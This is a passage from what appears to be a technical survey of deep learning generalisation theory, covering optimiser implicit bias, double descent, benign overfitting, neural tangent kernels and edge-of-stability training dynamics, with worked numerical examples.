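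Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this approximation changes the limit. Late in training, the gradient is much smaller than the constant, so only the linear term of the polynomial matters. Muon's steps are then proportional to the gradient, and on separable data it ends at the same separator as gradient descent. When the only training example is the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent and practical Muon both learn weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while ideal Muon learns equal weights.

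This applies to linear classifiers trained on the whole dataset at every step, and the change may come too late to matter in practice. With the default settings, the polynomial multiplies very small inputs by about 485, so the steps become proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's size is well below $2\times10^{-10}$. Ordinary training would rarely produce gradients that small. Wu and colleagues leave open whether large networks show a similar change late in training.

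A solution other than the one gradient descent picks can be better or worse. In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) compared gradient descent with ideal Muon without momentum, which they call spectral gradient descent. Each input is a signal matrix shared by its class plus a rank-1 noise matrix unique to that input. On average, a random 45% of the labels are wrong, so the classifier has to memorise noise to fit them.

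Only the arrangement of the noise differed between the two cases. When the noise matrices shared a singular direction, spectral gradient descent generalised almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the noise was scattered over many directions, gradient descent generalised much better. Both methods fitted all the training labels after one step in each case.

The model's formulas show why. The table uses their settings of 100 training examples and 100,000 noise dimensions, with noise 125 times as strong as the signal and exactly 45 wrong labels. The ratio in the table is the signal's contribution to the output on a fresh example divided by the typical size of the noise's contribution, so a large ratio means a low true error.

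| Noise | Method | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Gradient descent | 0.02 |
| Shared direction | Spectral gradient descent | 2.5 |
| Scattered | Gradient descent | 6.4 |
| Scattered | Spectral gradient descent, one step | 80 |
| Scattered | Spectral gradient descent, long training | 0.25 |

Spectral steps give every direction in the gradient the same size. When the noise shares one direction, that direction is large, and spectral steps shrink it to the size of the signal. When the noise is scattered, it occupies 100 directions, and after long training each has far more weight than the signal. After a single step, the signal still has full weight, so stopping early is much better with scattered noise, although the training error is zero both after one step and after long training.

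Stage-by-stage learning also depends on the optimiser. Braun and colleagues cite a study of two-layer linear regression in which spectral normalisation made the components grow more evenly, which weakened the preference for learning large ones early.

### Estimating the bias in practical networks

Exact theorems are out of reach for most networks that people train, so Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, tried to measure the bias instead. They assume that the trained parameters minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty $R$. At such a point the two gradients cancel:

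$$\nabla R(\theta)=-\nabla L_S(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute. We can then propose a family of penalties, such as $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, and choose the coefficients that make the two sides match most closely. A second version compares each training step with the step the loss gradient alone would produce.

The method recovered several penalties that were already known. For deep ReLU networks trained with explicit penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights, it was accurate when the penalties were of intermediate strength. It also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for stopping gradient descent early in linear regression, and a penalty related to flat minima that comes from taking steps of finite size.

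The approach was less successful with dropout, which theory links to a squared-weight penalty in linear models. Rudoler and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with various dropout rates and fitted such a penalty to each. The penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient, and classifiers retrained with the penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance. So a simple weight penalty does not fully describe what dropout does, even on an easy dataset.

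The version that uses only the final parameters cannot detect the preferences that this line of theory describes. When a solution to a regression problem fits the data exactly, the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is also zero, even though gradient descent from zero has found the shortest such solution. Detecting this preference would require information from the path of training, and Rudoler and colleagues do not test whether their step-by-step version can detect it.

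### From the solution to its error

The theorem on separable data applies to random labels as well as real ones. A linear model with more weights than examples can usually separate randomly labelled data, and gradient descent then converges to the maximum-margin separator. The bias alone therefore can't explain why a model generalises on real labels but not on random ones, which is the test Zhang and colleagues set. The difference has to come from the data, for example from how wide a margin the data allow.

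The regression example shows the same dependence. Gradient descent learns $(1,2)$ from the single example with target 5. If the true weights are $(1,2)$, its predictions are perfect. If they are $(5,0)$, it predicts 1 instead of 5 for the input $(1,0)$. Changing the units can reverse the outcome. If we divide the second measurement by ten before training, gradient descent learns weights that equal about $(4.81, 0.10)$ in the original units, which is close to $(5,0)$. A short solution generalises only if the measurements that matter are large enough for small weights on them to fit the data.

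In linear regression, however, we can connect the solution gradient descent picks to how well it generalises, because Koehler and colleagues bound the true loss of the minimum-norm solution. For some models, we can even calculate its test error exactly.

For deep networks, the link between gradient descent and a large margin is much weaker. A margin bound depends on the size of the margin, but the limit Lyu and Li identify may have a much smaller margin than the best network of the same architecture. Their theorem guarantees only that the smoothed margin will not fall below its value when the loss first crossed the threshold, and it gives no estimate of that value.

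## Exact predictions of test error in solvable models

The worst case determines how large a generalisation bound is. We can instead fix one data distribution and one training rule, and calculate the test error for a typical training set. In linear regression we can do this completely, because we know which solution training finds. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

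### A formula for linear regression

Suppose the shopper takes $p$ measurements of each of $m$ mangoes and uses them to predict a sweetness score. The measurements are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the inputs isotropic. The score is a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the squared length of the true weight vector is $r^2$. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess error of the minimum-norm solution, meaning its average squared distance from the best possible prediction on a fresh mango. As $m$ and $p$ grow with the ratio $\gamma=p/m$ fixed, the excess error tends to

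$$R(\gamma)=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{for }\gamma<1\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \text{for }\gamma>1\end{cases}$$

The term with $r^2$ is the error from lost signal. With more measurements than mangoes, the training inputs span only $m$ of the $p$ dimensions. The minimum-norm solution has no component outside that span, so it misses a share $1-1/\gamma$ of the signal. The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the error from fitting noise. This error is unbounded at $\gamma=1$, where only one weight vector fits the data and its weights must be huge to reproduce the noise. When $\gamma>1$, many weight vectors fit, and the shortest one spreads the noise over more measurements.

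The table uses $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$. Its last column gives the exact average error for Gaussian measurements of 200 mangoes, which is already close to the limit.

| $\gamma$ | Measurements per mango | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess error | Exact average, 200 mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 220 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 1.8 | 360 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
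| 10 | 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Predicting a score of zero for every mango would give an excess error of 5. The error peaks near $\gamma=1$, falls to about 3.5 at $\gamma=1.8$, and then climbs back towards 5 as the learned weights shrink. Beyond the peak, it never gets as low as it does with few measurements, where it is only 0.11 at $\gamma=0.1$. This model reproduces the peak but shows no benefit from overparameterisation. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, an interpolating solution is always worse than predicting zero.

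The formula also implies that more data can make predictions worse, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 200 measurements per mango and the same signal and noise, the excess error is about 3.5 for 100 mangoes, 9.5 for 180 and 1.0 for 400. The error rises between 100 and 180 mangoes because it peaks when the number of mangoes equals the number of measurements.

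Overparameterisation does not help with isotropic inputs, because each added measurement is unrelated to the others and the signal is spread thinly over all of them. Suppose instead that ripeness determines sweetness, and every measurement is a noisy reading of ripeness. Each new measurement then adds information about ripeness, and the errors in the readings average out. Hastie and colleagues analysed inputs of this kind, with a few hidden factors behind many features, and found that for natural parameter choices the test error falls steadily beyond $\gamma=1$ and is lowest as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. Overparameterisation can also help when the smaller model leaves out features that the label depends on, though the test error then eventually rises again.

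The same structure determines whether interpolating the training data gives the lowest test error. With isotropic inputs, ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, always has lower test error than the minimum-norm solution if the penalty is well tuned. When the features depend on hidden factors and far outnumber the examples, the best penalty shrinks to zero, which gives the minimum-norm solution.

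### Double descent in networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, coined the term double descent for test error that falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows. Physicists had seen similar behaviour in simple models as early as 1995. Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with random Fourier features, which amount to a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay fixed at random values. The test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak.

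They attribute the second descent to the size of the weights. A larger model contains more functions that fit the data, and some have smaller norms. In an illustration with ten data points, the scaled norm of the coefficients fell from 695 with 40 random ReLU features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

Belkin and colleagues also reported a peak for a fully connected network with one trained hidden layer. With 4,000 images of digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), or one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each image. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) disputes this evidence, pointing out that the method of choosing the starting weights changed at exactly the size where the second descent begins, so the peak may be an artefact of that change. It accepts that double descent is real for linear regression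 and for models with fixed features.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent in a variety of modern networks. In one setup, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they made 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong and trained ResNets for up to 4,000 epochs. Test error could also rise and fall again during a single long training run. Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error, and conjectured that the peak occurs where this number is close to the size of the training set. Training for longer raises the number, so a network can pass through the peak as it trains. Adding examples can move a network that was past the peak back onto it, and the updated paper reports that even quadrupling the training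 set sometimes made test error worse.

Many practitioners never see a peak in test error. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, describes double descent as appearing without early stopping or regularisation, both of which practitioners commonly use. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), this may be why double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

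The second descent looks less paradoxical if we don't measure complexity by parameter count. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated the effective number of parameters used by networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10. On the training images this number kept rising with network size, but on test images it fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. Wilson likewise found that an effective dimension closely tracked the second descent in both a ResNet and a linear model with random features.

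### When fitting noise is harmless

At $\gamma=10$ in the table, fitting the noise adds only 0.1 to the test error, while the lost signal adds 4.5. The total would be small if the signal lay in a few directions where the inputs vary strongly, and many directions where they vary weakly were left to absorb the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that this is essentially the only way for the minimum-norm solution to fit noisy labels exactly and still come close to the best possible error.

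Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the $k$ strongest directions and let $s_k$ be the total variance of the others, which we can then count in two ways:

$$r_k=\frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{s_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\dots}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both quantities equal their number. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $m$. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

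$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{m}+\frac{m}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the error. The term $k^*/m$ is the usual cost of estimating $k^*$ weights, and $m/R_{k^*}$ is the cost of hiding the noise in the remaining directions. The bounds above and below match up to constants, so no cleverer proof could remove either term.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.001. Ignoring constants, the noise adds $0.01+0.01$, or 2%, of its variance to the test error. With only 2,000 weak directions, $m/R_{k^*}$ would be 0.5 and the noise would increase the error substantially. The solution would lose the signal if the total variance of the weak directions, which is 100 here, were much larger than the number of examples.

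For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink barely fast enough for their sum to be finite, for example like $1/(k\ln^2 k)$. Benign overfitting is much more common when the dimension is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. The theorem also requires the inputs to have independent components along the principal directions, and the features inside a neural network do not satisfy this. The result does not automatically carry over to other implicit biases. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when training minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

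Overfitting in neural networks seems to fall between harmless and disastrous. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained ResNets to fit every label of a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) after flipping some of the labels. As the training set grew, the test error settled above zero, at a level that rose with the share of flipped labels. They call this tempered overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, regression error grows without limit, and a classifier ends up no better than guessing.

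The shopper's overfitting is tempered if she predicts each mango's sweetness from the most similar mango in the notebook. With enough mangoes, that mango has almost the same true sweetness, but the prediction also copies the noise in its recorded score, so the excess error tends to $\sigma^2$. For networks, stopping early avoids most of this harm. Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers. Networks stopped at the best moment approached zero test error despite the wrong labels, while those trained to interpolation did not.

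### Very wide networks as kernel regression

The same kind of calculation extends to some neural networks. If we make a network very wide and keep the usual scale of starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, yet the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

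This is linear regression on fixed features, the gradients of the network's output at the start of training. The predictions depend on these features only through their inner products, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x')$, which measure the similarity of two inputs under the network. The function $K$ is called the neural tangent kernel, and regression with such a similarity function is called kernel regression.

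Mallinar and colleagues use a formula for its test error that several groups derived with methods from statistical physics. It splits the target function into patterns, the eigenfunctions of the kernel. Pattern $i$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which is large if the kernel favours it, and a coefficient $v_i$, which is large if the target contains much of it. Without a ridge penalty, the expected squared error on fresh noisy labels is approximately

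$$\frac{m}{m-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\right),\qquad \mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ takes the value that makes the $\mathcal L_i$ add up to $m$. The learnability $\mathcal L_i$ is the share of pattern $i$ that training recovers, so $m$ examples provide $m$ units of learnability to divide among the patterns. If there are $p$ patterns with equal eigenvalues, each has learnability $m/p=1/\gamma$. Substituting this and subtracting $\sigma^2$ gives exactly the formula for isotropic regression above $\gamma=1$.

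When the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like $i^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>1$, the error tends to $\alpha$ times the noise variance $\sigma^2$ as the training set grows, so the overfitting is tempered. For ReLU networks in the kernel limit with inputs on a $d$-dimensional sphere, $\alpha=(d+1)/d$. The error therefore tends to 10% above the noise variance when $d=10$, and the overfitting is closer to benign in higher dimensions. A Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink much faster, and its overfitting is catastrophic.

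The derivations are not rigorous, but the predictions match kernel regression closely even for modest training sets. In experiments with artificial kernels and 1,024 examples, Mallinar and colleagues measured errors of about $\alpha\sigma^2$ across a range of $\alpha$. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theory also accurately predicts the test performance of linearised networks on arbitrary targets, once it accounts for the structure of the input data.

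The kernel limit's weakness is that real networks learn their features. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, and the target is the square of one coordinate, minus its average. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it gives the same eigenvalue to each of about 500,000 quadratic patterns. With 10,000 examples, the learnability of each is at most 0.02, and the kernel method misses at least 96% of the target's variance. A network that learns features can turn its hidden weights towards the one coordinate that matters. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that such networks need fewer examples than kernel methods, and say the kernel limit often overestimates how much data a network needs.

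Whether a network learns features depends partly on how its output is scaled. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 30, the hidden weights barely moved while the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three target units. Very wide networks can also learn features if we shrink the last layer's weights more strongly as the width increases, but there is no general formula like the one above for their test error.

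### Average-case predictions or worst-case bounds

Simon and colleagues want deep learning theory as a whole to look more like these calculations than like generalisation bounds. They call this programme learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. Researchers would study how training proceeds, describe aggregate quantities such as the test loss, and favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

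They argue that networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee, and that the reasons must lie in the training process and in the structure of natural data, which a bound for all distributions has to ignore. They also argue that deep learning is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can record every weight and gradient, so an experiment can quickly expose a wrong prediction. Large systems also often behave simply in aggregate, as a gas does even though nobody can follow its molecules. For instance, the test loss of large networks falls as a power law in the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation.

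No existing theory robustly predicts the exponents of those power laws from the data and the architecture, so researchers fit them to measurements. The solvable models that learn features each cover a special case. But theory about how to scale the learning rate with width is already useful, because it lets engineers tune the rate on a small model and reuse the value on a much larger one.

A worst-case guarantee requires less knowledge of the data than these predictions do. To use the formula for isotropic regression, the shopper would have to know the strength of the signal and the noise, and that the measurements are unrelated to each other. If the measurements were all noisy readings of ripeness, the formula would be badly wrong, and the calculation would not reveal the error. The countable-hypothesis bound needs only independent examples, the training loss and the size of the compressed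 file. It also holds for a finite training set, whereas many of these formulas are exact only in a limit.

Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will break down for some small or specially constructed systems, and want the theory to specify where. This limitation is reasonable in an explanation of why networks usually work, but it matters more to someone who needs assurance about one particular network, which may be an exception. Testing on held-out data would reveal such a failure, but only after training, while a bound for a set of parameters covers every network in the set before anyone trains one.

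## Step size, curvature and flat minima

Most theorems about which solution gradient descent reaches assume small steps. Practitioners use larger steps because small ones make training slow. The step size then also affects which solution is reached, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply for its steps.

### The limit on curvature

Take a loss with a single parameter, $L(x)=\tfrac12ax^2$, which has curvature $a$ everywhere and its minimum at 0. The gradient is $ax$, so each step multiplies $x$ by the same factor:

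$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,x_t$$

If $a$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, the factor is between $-1$ and 1, and $x$ shrinks towards the minimum. If $a$ is larger than $2/\eta$, the factor is below $-1$, and every step jumps across the minimum and lands further away. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. A curvature of 150 then gives a factor of $-0.5$, while a curvature of 250 gives $-1.5$. At $-1.5$, the distance from the minimum grows about 58-fold in ten steps.

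With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, has perpendicular eigenvectors, and close to a minimum gradient descent behaves along each one as it does in the one-parameter problem. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is at most $2/\eta$. Researchers call such a minimum stable.

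The limit rules out some solutions that fit the data perfectly. Mulayoff and Michaeli (*Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, 2020) studied linear networks. The simplest has two weights and outputs $w_1w_2x$. If the correct slope is 1 and the inputs have an average square of 1, every pair with $w_1w_2=1$ is a perfect fit, and its sharpness under the mean squared error is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. The sharpness is 4 at $(1,1)$ and about 800 at $(20,0.05)$, so a step size of 0.01 allows the first pair and excludes the second. When they started gradient descent next to a sharp solution, it moved along the valley of solutions until it reached one that was flat enough.

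### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training itself pushes the sharpness up to the limit. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continually but stayed below the limit of 600.

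With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature. The swings grew, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The parameters would have diverged on a quadratic, but here the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

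They also cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit, so the larger step size had been keeping it lower. They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, with two different losses, and in a Transformer trained on text.

Training would be very slow if gradient descent had to avoid the edge of stability. When a VGG, a deep convolutional network, was trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with an approximation of infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay under the stability limit on sharpness, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. The limit at that step size is 12.5, so the faster run reached a very different region of parameter space.

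Researchers have not yet explained why the sharpness rises. It rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification, the sharpness usually falls again at the end of training because the curvature of that loss approaches zero as the margins grow.

### Why the sharpness comes back down

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss changes as the parameters move. The two-parameter loss $L(x,s)=\tfrac12sx^2$ shows why this change prevents divergence. Its curvature in the $x$ direction is $s$, and its gradient with respect to $s$ is $\tfrac12x^2$, so each step lowers $s$ by $\tfrac12\eta x^2$, whatever the sign of $x$.

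Suppose $\eta=0.01$, and training starts at $s=210$ and $x=1$. The curvature is above 200, so $x$ changes sign at every step and grows, reaching a size of about 15 after 35 steps. By then the oscillation has reduced $s$ to 200. After that $x$ shrinks, and $s$ ends at about 189.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, extended this argument, which Damian and colleagues had published in 2023, to a description of the whole path of training. Let $\bar w$ be the average position of the parameters over a few steps, $u$ the direction of greatest curvature, $x$ the current displacement along it, and $S$ the sharpness. The gradient at the actual position is approximately

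$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The second term makes the parameters bounce, and it averages to zero because $x$ keeps changing sign. The third term does not average to zero, because $x^2$ is never negative. The averaged path therefore follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\Big]$$

where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the average of $x^2$. This equation, which they call a central flow, describes training on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness that nobody added. Only one penalty strength keeps the sharpness at $2/\eta$ when the loss gradient alone would increase it:

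$$\sigma^2(t)=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S(w),-\nabla L(w)\rangle}{\|\nabla S(w)\|^2}$$

Below the limit there are no swings and therefore no penalty.

They tested the equation on a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second direction reached it at about step 3,600. A general version of the equation, which allows for several directions at the limit, stayed close to the real parameters, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted away. The equation for a single direction also predicted the size of the swings.

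The derivation is informal, so these measurements are the main evidence for it. For one simple function, though, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$.

### The rescaling objection

A preference for low sharpness helps explain generalisation only if flat solutions generalise better. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly make no such claim. Dinh and colleagues raised a well-known objection in 2017, which Mulayoff and Michaeli summarise. Doubling the weights that enter a ReLU unit and halving those that leave it changes the sharpness but not the network's function. Repeating this can make any minimum as sharp as one likes without changing any predictions. For example, the pairs $(1,1)$ and $(20,0.05)$ give the same outputs but have sharpness of 4 and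 800.

High sharpness therefore doesn't prove poor generalisation, but low sharpness may still guarantee something about the function. In the two-weight network, the sharpness $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ is never less than $4|w_1w_2|$, where $w_1w_2$ is the slope of the function. Rescaling can make a function with a gentle slope sharp, but it can't reduce the sharpness below this limit, which is high when the slope is steep. A large step size also prevents gradient descent from settling at the sharp versions of a function. Measuring sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size partly solves the problem, because rescaling has almost no effect on the result. The most successful measure in the tests by Jiang and colleagues does this.

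However, low sharpness does not always restrict the function a network learns. If the training inputs of a linear network do not span every direction, the weights can change in the unseen directions without affecting the loss. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that solutions with different predictions on new inputs can then have the same sharpness.

### A guarantee for networks with one input

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved that low sharpness does restrict the function when a ReLU network has one input and one hidden layer. The graph of such a function consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. They considered stable solutions that fit the training data exactly under the squared error and have no kink exactly at a training point. Every such solution satisfies

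$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12$$

The left-hand side adds up the changes of slope at the kinks, each multiplied by a weight $g(x)$ that depends only on the training inputs. The weight is largest near the centre of the inputs and zero beyond the outermost ones.

The proof shows that every choice of weights that produces a function $f$ has a sharpness of at least $1+2\int|f''|g$. The sharpness of a stable solution cannot exceed $2/\eta$, and combining the two inequalities gives the bound. The rescaling objection does not affect the proof, because the first inequality holds for every choice of weights.

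If the inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, $g$ is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. With a step size of 0.4, the right-hand side is 2, so the slope can change by at most about 14 at the centre, but by as much as 11,600 at 0.9. With a step size of 0.01, the limit at the centre rises to about 710. In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the step size when training was near a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother function.

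Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement of an exact fit, but their bound has an extra term that grows with the training loss. They also showed that gradient descent with a fixed step size usually cannot fit noisy labels exactly. With $m$ evenly spaced inputs, neighbouring labels differ by random amounts over a distance of order $1/m$, so a function that fits them has slopes of order $m$ that change at about $m$ places. The total change of slope is then of order $m^2$. Gradient descent can therefore settle at an exact fit only if the step size is at most of order $1/m^2$, however many hidden units the network has.

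This restriction leads to a covering argument. Away from the edges of the data, where $g$ is not too small, the stable solutions belong to a class of functions with a limited total change of slope. The logarithm of this class's covering number at distance $\alpha$ grows only like $\alpha^{-1/2}$. The covering bound is then of order

$$\alpha+\frac{\alpha^{-1/4}}{\sqrt m}$$

which is smallest when $\alpha$ is about $m^{-2/5}$. The generalisation gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples this rate is 0.025, ignoring constants. The number of hidden units does not appear, and the training loss needs no explicit penalty, because the step size keeps the solution inside the class.

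Qiao and colleagues illustrated the theory with 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function and a network with 100 hidden units. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent learned a function with few straight pieces, but with a step size of 0.01 it began to fit the noise. The error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because very large steps allow only functions that are too simple.

The guarantee does not cover inputs near the edges of the data. For evenly spread inputs, it can cover the middle two thirds of the range. It applies to any solution with low enough sharpness, but does not prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution with a low training loss.

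### High-dimensional inputs and other losses

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer whose inputs are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, most of the data lie near the edge of the ball. The paper proves that the gap between training and true loss still shrinks to zero for all stable solutions, but in the worst case no faster than $m^{-2/(d+1)}$. At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data when $d = 10$ and about $10^{15}$ times as much when $d = 100$. For the small-weight solutions that weight decay favours, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/4}$, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it in any dimension.

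A flat solution can still have large weights on hidden units that are active on very few examples, because such units barely affect the average curvature of the loss. The theorem multiplies the contribution of a unit that switches on at distance $t$ from the centre of the ball by a factor of about $(1-t)^{d+2}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. At $t=0.5$ this factor is 0.125 for one input and 0.00024 for ten. A high-dimensional ball also has room for exponentially many such units, each active on its own small cap near the surface. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

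They observed it in a network with 2,048 hidden units trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness stayed near the limit of 2.2, but each hidden unit was active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, which is the error a network would have against the true function if it had memorised the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all the units stayed active and the error was 0.055.

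The link between flatness and generalisation also depends on the loss and the architecture. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, a conference tutorial by Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), explains that with the logistic loss, a network that confidently memorises every training label can be arbitrarily flat. The curvature of this loss shrinks as the margin grows, and is about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The same effect lowers the sharpness late in training with cross-entropy. A generalisation guarantee for the logistic loss therefore has to assume more than low sharpness.

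Depth can reverse the effect of flatness. The tutorial considers recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from a limited number of random measurements, using a model that writes the vector as an entry-by-entry product of several factors. It measures flatness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. With two factors, the flattest solutions recover the vector exactly. As the number of factors grows, they become less sparse and recovery becomes poor.

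### Test error and mini-batch noise

Experiments on ordinary networks give some support to the idea that flat minima generalise better. According to Mulayoff and Michaeli, several studies found that larger steps and smaller batches lead SGD to flatter minima and to lower test error. But changing the step size or batch size also changes other things about training, so these correlations do not show that flatness causes the lower test error. Wu, Wang and Fazel also point to experiments in which very flat minima overfit.

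Small batches might matter because the gradient varies slightly between batches, and this noise makes it harder to stay in a sharp valley. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues confirmed that smaller batches lower the sharpness, but with SGD the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, and no formula predicted it from the step size and batch size. Mulayoff and colleagues proved that SGD can be stable on average only if the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, so their one-input bound applies to SGD too.

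The edge of stability occurs in full-batch gradient descent, and the one-input guarantee holds for it too, so the preference for low sharpness does not come from minibatch noise. The noise does not seem essential for good test accuracy either. Geiping and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch training matched SGD on CIFAR-10 with modern networks, but they added explicit regularisation to replace the effect of the noise. Their result therefore does not show that plain full-batch gradient descent would have done as well.

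## Whether randomly drawn solutions generalise as well as trained ones

A flat minimum takes up more of parameter space than a sharp one, so a random search would also tend to find flat minima. Most parameter settings that fit the training data may therefore predict new examples well, and gradient descent may be only a fast way to find one of them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*.

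Guess-and-check directly tests whether randomly drawn solutions generalise as well as trained ones. It draws all of a network's parameters at random and repeats this until the network fits every training example. The resulting network is a random draw from all the interpolating solutions. If it generalises, the reason must lie in the architecture and the data, because the search does not favour any of these solutions over the others.

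### A bound for random solutions

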